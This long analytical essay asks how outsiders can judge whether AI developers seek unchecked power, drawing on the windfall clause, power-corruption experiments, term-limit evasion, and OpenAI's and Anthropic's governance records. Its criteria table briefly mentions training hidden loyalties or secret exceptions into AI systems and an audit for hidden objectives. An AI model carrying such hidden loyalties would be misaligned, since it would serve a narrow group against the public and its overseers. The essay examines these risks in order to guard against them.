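Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against developing AGI in secret in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that the public typically hears of a new capability three to nine months after a developer first has it, and predicts that company leaders will conceal AGI for longer while using it to build stronger AI. A few dozen people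 would then judge whether the systems were safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected government officials would make the major decisions, and could use the systems to take power.

His remedy starts with chief executives promising publicly not to build AGI in secret. Once their systems reach agreed scores, companies would publish their best internal results and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. They would not release the models' weights, the numerical values that would let anyone run a copy.

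Openness has to be judged item by item, because a company could publish plenty of research and still hide what its newest system can do. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* separates openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and finds the longer-term effects of openness complex.

Leaders may have innocent reasons for secrecy. Kokotajlo expects them to fear public backlash, competitors racing faster and being shut down, and he grants that disclosure would inform some bad actors sooner. He thinks people exaggerate this danger, and cites the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also warns against being reassured by a company's closeness to the White House, because a would-be dictator inside an AI project would want to inform the president early so that the president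 would see any later whistleblower as a traitor.

One reply to the essay objects that openness would not spread power, because whoever chooses the goals of a vastly superhuman AI system would still hold all of it. If the developers told the president, power might pass to him. The objection has merit, and Kokotajlo himself expects the same tiny group to keep making the decisions. Disclosure gives outsiders without a veto a chance to intervene while they still can.

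### Promises to share the gains

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says he thinks the principle is valuable because people can establish the expectation before anyone has a strong selfish interest in flouting it. Because endorsing the principle requires no sacrifice, an early endorsement is weak evidence of good intentions, but abandoning it once the technology has arrived would be stronger evidence of bad ones.

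The windfall clause turns a similar ideal into a contract. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. If $p$ is a firm's annual profit as a fraction of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, its donation as a fraction of the same total is

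$$D(p)=\begin{cases}0 & p\le 0.001\\ 0.01\,(p-0.001) & 0.001<p\le 0.01\\ 0.00009+0.2\,(p-0.01) & 0.01<p\le 0.1\\ 0.01809+0.5\,(p-0.1) & p>0.1\end{cases}$$

In the proposal's main example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, about 2% of that year's world output of $268 trillion. It would give away about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profits. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing.

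O'Keefe and colleagues call signing the clause a "convincing, costly signal" of the intention to develop AI ethically. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise says that profit-sharing lets developers "powerfully demonstrate" their commitment to the common good. But O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the clause is cheap, in order to show that directors may lawfully sign it. They give the firm in their example a 1% chance of earning enough profit to trigger the clause, assume that it would then owe the same sum every year, and discount future payments at 10% a year. The expected cost is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

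The signal's cost therefore depends on how likely the firm thinks it is to win. By the same calculation, a firm that put its chances at 50% would face an expected cost of more than $32 billion. Signing at that point would be a much stronger signal, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to become less willing to sign as the profits become more likely. Signing early also brings immediate benefits that a control-seeker would value, including public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of expropriation.

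The clause's larger weakness is that it shares money but not control. A firm with profits equal to half of world output would donate about 44% of them and keep a sum equal to 28% of world output. In a much richer world, a ruler might be able to be generous while giving up very little. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of work by Bostrom and others, suggests that a tiny share of future output could give every human an income of $40,000.

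Firms could also try to evade the clause by shifting profits to subsidiaries, paying them out as dividends, or selling the AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose contract terms against the first of these and rely mainly on existing law for the other two. In a shorter 2019 paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot by itself stop a firm that intentionally breaks its legal commitments. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add that firms need a reason to join and must believe that the commitments are credible.

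An observer should also check who receives the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticises a variant of the windfall clause that would give the windfall to the chief executive. That would shift control of the profits from a broad group of shareholders, including pension funds, to one person.

### Comparing the criteria

The table shows how a control-seeker might respond to each criterion and why a benefit-seeker might fail it. The judgements about faking assume that nobody outside the organisation has unrestricted access.

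| Criterion and original purpose | What to observe | What a control-seeker would do | Ease of faking | Innocent reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use (Forethought; safeguard) | Specifications, contract terms and test results | Write in exceptions for himself | Easy on paper, harder under outside testing | Unclear law, lost productivity |
| Audits for hidden loyalties (Forethought; safeguard) | Whether auditors see training data and code | Let auditors only query the model | Easy with narrow audits | Trade secrets, private data |
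| Transparency (Forethought; safeguard) | Who knows about internal systems and their uses | Brief only allies | Fairly easy, by omission | National security, legal risk |
| Divided decision-making (Forethought; safeguard) | Who can block the leader | Appoint loyal overseers | Easy if he picks them | Need for quick decisions |
| Shared access (Forethought; safeguard) | Which outsiders can use the best systems | Share a weaker version | Moderate | Danger of misuse |
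| Warning signs (Davidson; risk indicators) | Leads, revenues, automation and oversight | Automate first and promise limits later | Hard for revenues, easier for internal safeguards | Better products, real military threats |
| Sale of internal models (Cotra; safeguard) | Gap between models in use and on sale | Hide a model or price it out of reach | Moderate | Model unsafe to sell |
| AI that obeys the law (Cotra; safeguard) | Training records and internal controls | Train in a hidden exception | Easy without inspection | Conflicting or unclear laws |
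| No secret AGI (Kokotajlo; safeguard) | Internal scores, safety case, researchers' access | Report old results | Fairly easy | Fear of theft or faster rivals |
| Common good principle (Bostrom; moral norm) | Endorsement and any later retreat | Endorse it | Very easy | Dispute over wording |
| Windfall clause (O'Keefe and colleagues; safeguard and signal) | A binding contract and who receives the money | Sign early and evade later | Easy while profits are remote | Competitors have not signed |

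None of these sources reports testing a set of criteria against what actors later did. Doing so would be difficult because nobody has yet had transformative AI and the chance to seize a major country with it. The audit experiment tested whether investigators could find a hidden objective, not whether developers who permit audits go on to behave well. The measures of democratic health come from social scientists' studies of real countries, but they concern governments, so their success would not show that Davidson's other indicators work for companies.

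In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson guesses that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years is about 10%, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends alone. Much of his worry comes from how fast he expects AI to advance and how weakly the law constrains companies and the president, and his forecast does not rest mainly on his list.

Counting how many criteria an actor passes would also be a mistake, because the criteria overlap. Transparency, the sale of internal models and the ban on secret AGI all depend on a company admitting which models it has, so a company that successfully hid a model could falsely pass all three.

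### When suspicion becomes a reason to seize control

A reader who replied to Forethought's report described, without endorsing it, how leaders might respond cynically. In the name of preventing a coup, they could install allies to supervise or run AI companies and could act against people they dislike. Their real precaution would be to ensure that anyone who did seize power was on their side. Leaders who believed in the danger might also speed up the race with China.

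Another reply contains an argument that a well-meaning person could use to justify seizing power. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Anyone who thinks an AI takeover is more than 10% likely, and that seizing power would prevent it, can conclude that he ought to seize power. A third participant answered that a coup leader would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use humans to keep it in check because most of them would oppose him, so he might cause the AI takeover he feared.

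The head of an AI project can reason in the same way, as the fictional Nathan Reeves did when he feared what the Pentagon would do with his work. Forethought lists the belief that not seizing power would lead to an unacceptable outcome as one possible motive for a coup. Kokotajlo used to think the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first, but he gave up that view because he now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt even them.

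The objection is a reason to examine who would gain from a proposed safeguard, even when a critic of the AI companies proposes it. A president who calls a developer dangerous and puts his own appointee in charge of it has transferred control to himself. If he instead requires independent audits of every developer and of the military's own AI, he has also limited his own power. A company that cites a rival's ambitions deserves the same scrutiny, particularly if it wants to be exempt from the audits it recommends for the rival.

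Forethought hopes that leaders will accept limits on everyone while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason for accepting limits weakens once one actor takes the lead, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It expects more resistance where removing a safeguard requires someone else's consent. For instance, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and legislators who would lose access to information about an AI project have a reason to fight to keep that access.

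## Experiments and history: how people act once they hold power

Someone who behaves well while others can stop her may behave differently once they can't. Nobody has yet seen the head of an AI company gain unchecked power, so the evidence on how often this happens has to come from other settings. Researchers have given students small amounts of power and tallied how presidents responded when the law required them to leave office.

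Powerful people may be more corrupt than others because power changed them, or because corrupt people were more eager to get it. An experimenter who assigns power at random can separate the two explanations.

### Students dividing money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) treat power as having two parts: how many people depend on a leader and how many options the leader has. They recruited 478 students from business classes at a Swiss university and randomly chose 162 to be leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split money with followers in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to add 20 to each follower's share, or take an extra 50 while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them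 an extra 150 points while the followers lost 180.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) repeated the design at another European university and analysed the decisions of 149 leaders. The table compares how often leaders took extra money at their followers' expense. The first results column gives probabilities from a statistical model, and the second gives simple shares.

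| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more followers made leaders greedier in the first experiment but not in the second. Having more options made them greedier in both, but the fourth option was also three times as lucrative as the third, so the design doesn't fully separate the effect of power from that of temptation. In the second experiment, about a quarter of leaders took the extra 50 points whether or not they had a fourth option. Nearly all the increase in greed came from the 22% who took the extra 150 when they could. Many people who pass up a modest gain may therefore still take a large one, which is a reason for caution about an executive who has so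 far passed up only modest gains.

The second result depends on which leaders are included. Giurge and colleagues excluded 14 leaders because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When they included them, the effect of extra options was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may take less when they can identify the people they are taking from.

Bendahan and colleagues ran another experiment that compared what leaders said with what they did. They first asked 270 students which option a responsible leader should choose, and only 3% named the selfish one. They then told the students the results. The main analysis covered 168 leaders over 15 rounds. All began with one follower and three options, but 72, chosen at random, gained two more followers after the fifth round and a lucrative fourth option after the tenth.

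Of the leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 13 of the 67 who gained power (19%) avoided selfish choices throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same (47%). The extra power made a large difference, but more than half of the leaders without it also did what they had said a responsible leader wouldn't do. Almost no one had endorsed the selfish option, so an observer could not have used the leaders' answers to pick out those who would live up to them.

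Earlier conduct was a somewhat better guide. Before the leaders were chosen, the students had played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they both cooperate. Students who played selfishly, and those who scored low for honesty on a personality questionnaire, tended to make more selfish decisions in their first five rounds as leader. But gaining power did not change honest leaders measurably less than it changed others.

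Other researchers have found that character matters more than this. Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by DeCelles and others in which people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act selfishly once they had power. In their own experiment, the estimated effect of power was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes a later study that also linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Outsiders can hardly use testosterone to judge a chief executive, since they would need saliva samples to measure it.

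Other experiments also have mixed results. Giurge and colleagues describe experiments in which power made people more willing to lie for their own benefit but less willing to lie for someone else's. In another experiment, power made people more selfish, but the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. Many earlier experiments asked participants to recall a time when they had power or to play a manager, which may have led them to act as they thought the experimenters expected. The money-sharing games largely avoid this problem because the leaders could actually take other people's money.

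The leaders could not take very much, though. Those in the 15-round experiment earned about $59 on average. They were about 21 years old, faced no punishment, and remained anonymous to the people they harmed. The head of an AI company has a reputation to lose and may have a board that can dismiss her, but the prize could be vastly larger. The experiments also chose leaders by lot, so they left out any tendency of power-hungry people to seek such jobs, which would add to the effects they measured. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to predict precisely how AI executives would behave. The experiments do give some support to the idea that people behave worse when they have more discretion and larger rewards, even if they sincerely expect to behave well.

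### Presidents at the end of their terms

National leaders face far larger temptations. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers nearly all countries whose constitutions limited presidential terms at any time since 2000. Presidents in 106 countries reached the end of their last permitted term a total of 234 times. They tried to keep power in about a third of these cases, and in about half of the cases outside the strongest democracies.

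About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so the president stayed in power in some form after roughly two in nine of all the expiring terms. That success rate was about twice the one-third chance of escape that made imitation worthwhile in the earlier worked example, although presidents with good prospects were presumably more likely to try. All of these presidents had held office under a constitution that said when they must leave, so a voter learns little about a new president's intentions from his acceptance of a term limit.

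No president in the study simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents had a new constitution drafted and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked the courts to interpret the limit away, or postponed elections. Some, like Vladimir Putin in 2008, installed a successor they hoped to control, but two-thirds of the presidents who tried this failed.

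Colombia's constitutional court was the only court that stopped a president's attempt to stay in office, when it blocked Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful attempts. Most failed attempts were constitutional amendments, and most of those failed because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature.

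The count depends on what qualifies as an attempt. Versteeg and colleagues included formal steps, such as starting an amendment or bringing a court case, but left out jokes and idle remarks. They also left out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who later admitted that he had wanted to stay but had not tried because he knew he would fail. This rule is sensible for measuring conduct, but it means the two-thirds who left on time include some who would have stayed if they could.

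The design of a term limit may affect how many leaders obey it. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave only temporarily, because they can hope to return, and that their rivals can grow stronger in the meantime. Someone designing limits for an AI company could also let leaders return after a break, but rivals may not be able to catch up during that break if AI progress is fast enough to make a short lead decisive.

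The one-third figure is not an estimate of how many AI executives would try to escape control. Chief executives rarely have a fixed date for leaving, so outsiders have no comparable moment at which to count how many try. An attempt to amend a constitution is also public, so opponents can organise against it, whereas a company can change who controls its systems without announcing it. Students, unions, clergy and opposition parties often defeated presidents' attempts. A company's leader is more exposed to pressure from staff, investors and customers, but could depend less on all of them as AI takes over more of the work.

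In other respects a president is harder to stop than a company's leader, because he commands an army and appoints officials, while a company is subject to a government that can investigate it or shut it down. The presidents' methods are the part of the comparison that applies best to AI companies. Most of those who wanted to stay in power worked within the existing rules to change them, often with an official body's approval. Outsiders watching an AI company should look closely at any change to a limit on its leader's power, especially when the limit is about to constrain the leader for the first time.

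### Screening for malevolent traits

Another way to use psychology is to keep the most dangerous people out of powerful jobs. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose developing tests that candidates can't easily manipulate, and using them to screen people such as heads of government and chief executives. They focus on four traits, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

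- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends.
- Narcissism, which combines an inflated sense of one's importance with a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy, marked by callousness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism, or pleasure in other people's suffering.

Most people have some of these tendencies mildly, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who have at least some of them to an extreme degree. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all seem to have combined narcissism with cruelty. They argue that a leader's personality affects how much harm he does, at least in an autocracy. They admit that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as war between great powers, is fairly weak.

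People are poor at spotting these traits unaided. Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and Churchill thought he could trust Stalin even though he knew Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler. Althaus and Baumann hope that a reliable test would turn private suspicion into common knowledge that opponents could not dismiss as slander.

Existing tests are not nearly good enough. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie in both. The widely used Psychopathy Checklist-Revised has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, because he can control himself well enough to stay out of trouble. Researchers have mostly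 studied prisoners, who are a poor guide to people with that much self-control.

Former colleagues could assess a candidate instead, but he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might show whether he feels pleasure, or no distress, at seeing others in pain. Scans would be harder to fake but would need much more research. Researchers would probably also have to develop the first scanning tests using people with a diagnosis, which would repeat the bias towards those who got caught.

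Even a good test would wrongly accuse many people, because extreme traits are rare. Althaus and Baumann give no accuracy figures, so suppose that 2% of candidates for top jobs are malevolent in their sense, and that a test flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 are malevolent and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980. The probability that a flagged candidate is malevolent is then

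$$\frac{18}{18+49} \approx 0.27,$$

so nearly three out of four accusations would be false. If 10% of candidates were malevolent, the probability would rise to about 67%. Althaus and Baumann think such people may be overrepresented among leaders, but nobody knows by how much.

If the 67 flagged candidates took a second test of the same quality, the probability would rise from 27% to about 87% for those flagged again, provided that the two tests erred independently. They might not, for example if both relied on the same hostile colleagues.

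Faking makes the first test even less useful. If malevolent candidates faked so well that it caught only 30% of them, it would flag 6 of them along with the same 49 innocent people. Of the 945 candidates who passed, 14 (about 1.5%) would be malevolent. If a company announced that its chief executive had passed, the public would have almost no more reason to trust him than before.

Whoever runs the test also gains power. A government could label its opponents psychopaths, and a founder could use a screening panel to block a rival for his job. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge the first danger and accept that judging people by innate traits instead of their actions may be unfair. They still think the stakes could justify intrusive checks for a few very powerful positions, as they do for top-secret security clearance. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours says it sometimes recommends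 working on the wider problem, but sees fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

Even a perfect personality test would miss many people who seek control. Nathan Reeves, the fictional project leader who seized the White House to prevent a war, need not be callous or cruel, and there is no reason to think that most of the students who took their followers' money were callous or cruel either. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and suggest that checks and balances and the separation of powers may already be among the best political protections against malevolent leaders. These protections also limit leaders whom no personality test would flag.

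## Private records and legal structures: who can overrule the leader

Checks and balances in a company depend on who has the legal power to overrule its leader, and founders usually settle that in private. OpenAI's founders argued about it by email, and those emails became public years later after one of them sued the others. Outsiders can now compare what the founders told each other about control with the legal structures they built.

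### What OpenAI's founders wanted in 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world.

A month later, Altman proposed a way to govern it in an email to Musk, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious. Altman added that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on this board. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

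The plan promised broad benefit but gave nobody outside the five a say in what counted as benefit. It did separate the person running the project from the people overseeing him. Altman ended that separation in 2019 when he became OpenAI's chief executive while sitting on its board.

In December 2015, a few days before OpenAI's public announcement, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Altman then wrote in a draft opening that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". In the published version, this became a statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He thought it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right short-term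 strategy for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup".

The founders may still have believed the promise they announced. Musk also complained in private about DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014, and what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". But the promise also helped OpenAI recruit scarce researchers, so it is weak evidence of the founders' aims.

### The 2017 negotiation

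By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They and Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating its terms. OpenAI (2024) published many of the letters from these negotiations in a post arguing that Musk had wanted a for-profit all along. Shivon Zilis, the go-between, told co-founder Greg Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the equity. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

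His proposal for the board was less one-sided than OpenAI's summary suggests. The summary quotes him saying he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". In the full email, which OpenAI printed below the summary, he continued, "but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors and the other founders three. As investors and independent members joined, the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. He added that if everyone else the founders had invited to the board opposed them, the founders should probably lose.

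But nothing in the email guaranteed that his share of the board would shrink. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every newcomer, which would have let him keep his majority if he changed his mind about giving up control later.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new form. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Five days later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was extremely important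 to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman feared that Elon Musk would keep control of OpenAI as it approached AGI "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual who left. Patell and Guest later raised similar worries about states.

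Their inference about Musk was reasonable, because someone who insists on a job he dislikes presumably values the authority that comes with it. Musk may have wanted that authority for its own sake, or because he thought nobody else could raise enough money to compete with Google, and we can't tell which from the email.

Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives too. They didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the question. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their own decisions.

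Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, and that he saw only two ways out: a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work. He resigned as co-chair in February.

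The other founders lost a wealthy backer by refusing Musk's terms, which is good evidence that they didn't want him in charge. It is weak evidence about how much power they wanted for themselves, because a founder who wanted control would also have refused to hand it to Musk.

### A board that could dismiss the chief executive

In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company that the nonprofit would govern. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. When Musk complained about the change in 2022, Altman drafted a reply saying he had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He pointed out that the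 board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

On paper this was a strong check on the chief executive. A charity's directors, who answered to no shareholders, could dismiss him and make his investors' stakes worthless.

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board, and gave the public almost no detail. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Sutskever signed it too. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

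Helen Toner, one of those three, later said in a podcast interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of a review into its leader.

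The crisis showed that OpenAI's directors needed more than legal power to replace Altman. They also needed staff willing to work for someone else and an investor willing to wait. Instead, the staff and the investor used their power to restore him. His return doesn't by itself show that he seeks unchecked power. Employees might rally in the same way to a good chief executive whom directors had dismissed without explanation, and many held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed.

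### The bargain with the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI's directors proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, they decided that the nonprofit would keep control. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change.

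The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation and Microsoft about 27%. Investors' profits no longer had a cap. In return for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several terms:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
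- A safety committee of the Foundation can order the company to hold back a model, and its chair may not sit on the corporation's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance of significant changes to its governance.

The formal process for dismissing Altman therefore still goes through the nonprofit. However, when the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, so for the Foundation to overrule the corporation, most of its directors would have had to overrule a board they belonged to. The duty to give notice is harder to evade, because the officials who receive the notice don't owe their positions to anyone at OpenAI.

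OpenAI's removal of its profit cap also matters for judging its aims. Like the windfall clause, the cap committed investors to give up extreme profits, and OpenAI dropped it as such profits became more plausible. But OpenAI needed investors' money to keep up with its rivals, so a company seeking broad benefit might have dropped the cap too.

### What the jury decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a federal jury found that he had sued too late. According to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates fell between August and November 2021 for two of his claims and in August 2022 for the third. The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the jury's finding.

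The court found that Musk knew, or should have known, about the move towards profit years before he sued. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had made or broken a binding promise to remain a nonprofit, or whether they had enriched themselves improperly. The jury also did not consider Musk's antitrust claims, which the court had kept separate. A ruling on the charity claims would have shown more about the founders' legal duties, but not what anyone wanted to do with AGI.

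Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026). His company xAI has since appealed to that court in a separate lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

He is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI of his accusations, though it gave them no support either.

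### Two readings of the same letters

Musk says he gave about $38 million to a charity, that its other founders told him it would remain one, and that they then used it to build a company and enrich themselves. Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit in September 2017 and Brockman's letter about the moral high ground fit this account. OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit as much as anyone, left when he couldn't run it, and sued after founding a competitor. The company he registered and his demands for equity support that. OpenAI adds that it sent him an advance copy of the 2019 announcement, and that in response he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

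These accounts are compatible, since Musk could have sought control in 2017 and still have had reason to feel misled in 2019. The letters are better evidence of what each man asked for than of his motives.

These records are also selective. A lawsuit brings out documents that bear on its legal claims. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's promises about its structure, so the public can read a lot about equity and board seats and much less about, for example, whom the founders would have allowed to use AGI for military purposes. Each side also publicises what helps it, as OpenAI did by quoting half of Musk's sentence about initial control. OpenAI's reprints have long passages blacked out.

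Further selection happens after a document reaches the court. Internal Tech Emails, the newsletter that published *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, tracks hundreds of cases and reviews more than 10,000 filings a year, but its full archive holds just over 250 documents. Its editor naturally picks documents that will interest readers, which favors quarrels over routine agreements.

Some revealing conversations were never written down. In December 2018, for example, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but preferred not to do so by email. Executives who have followed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI will presumably put even less in writing.

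Founders who never sue each other leave no such record. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed together, and nobody has published their early arguments about who should be in charge. Their silence should hardly change the legislator's estimate, because she would see no letters whether or not they had argued like Musk and Altman. For most developers, she has to rely on charters and share registers.

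### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up a public benefit corporation the next year. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explains that it thought this legal form insufficient because the form lets directors balance the public's interests against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. In 2023 the company therefore created a trust to elect some of its directors. The trust was designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

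Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, soon after Altman's removal. At that time the trust elected one of the five directors, but it now has the right to elect a majority. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the trust's power as set out in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The trustees can elect and remove directors, and those directors could dismiss Dario Amodei. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them first.

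The founders have a separate source of power through Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote in the LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the founders directs the whole block. Any four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on these matters, so Amodei needs the support of three other founders to do so.

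This voting power depends little on how much of the company the founders own. After the listing on 19 November 2026, each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, according to figures in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Their combined stakes are roughly a tenth of the company, which WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) values at around $1.5 trillion. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the founders' votes don't shrink when their holdings do. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and could do so without losing any votes. The pledge is evidence that they don't mainly want money, but it doesn't show how much they want control.

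Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), objects that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. That is slightly too strong, since they can vote, but they can't win a general vote that the founders contest. This protection from shareholders would help both a founder who wanted to delay a lucrative but dangerous model and one who simply wanted nobody to interfere.

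The trust is what restrains the founders. NPR reports that it appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-written digest of press reports, adds that one of the four can't be appointed or removed without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If so, the trustees can be sure of only three seats, one short of a majority.

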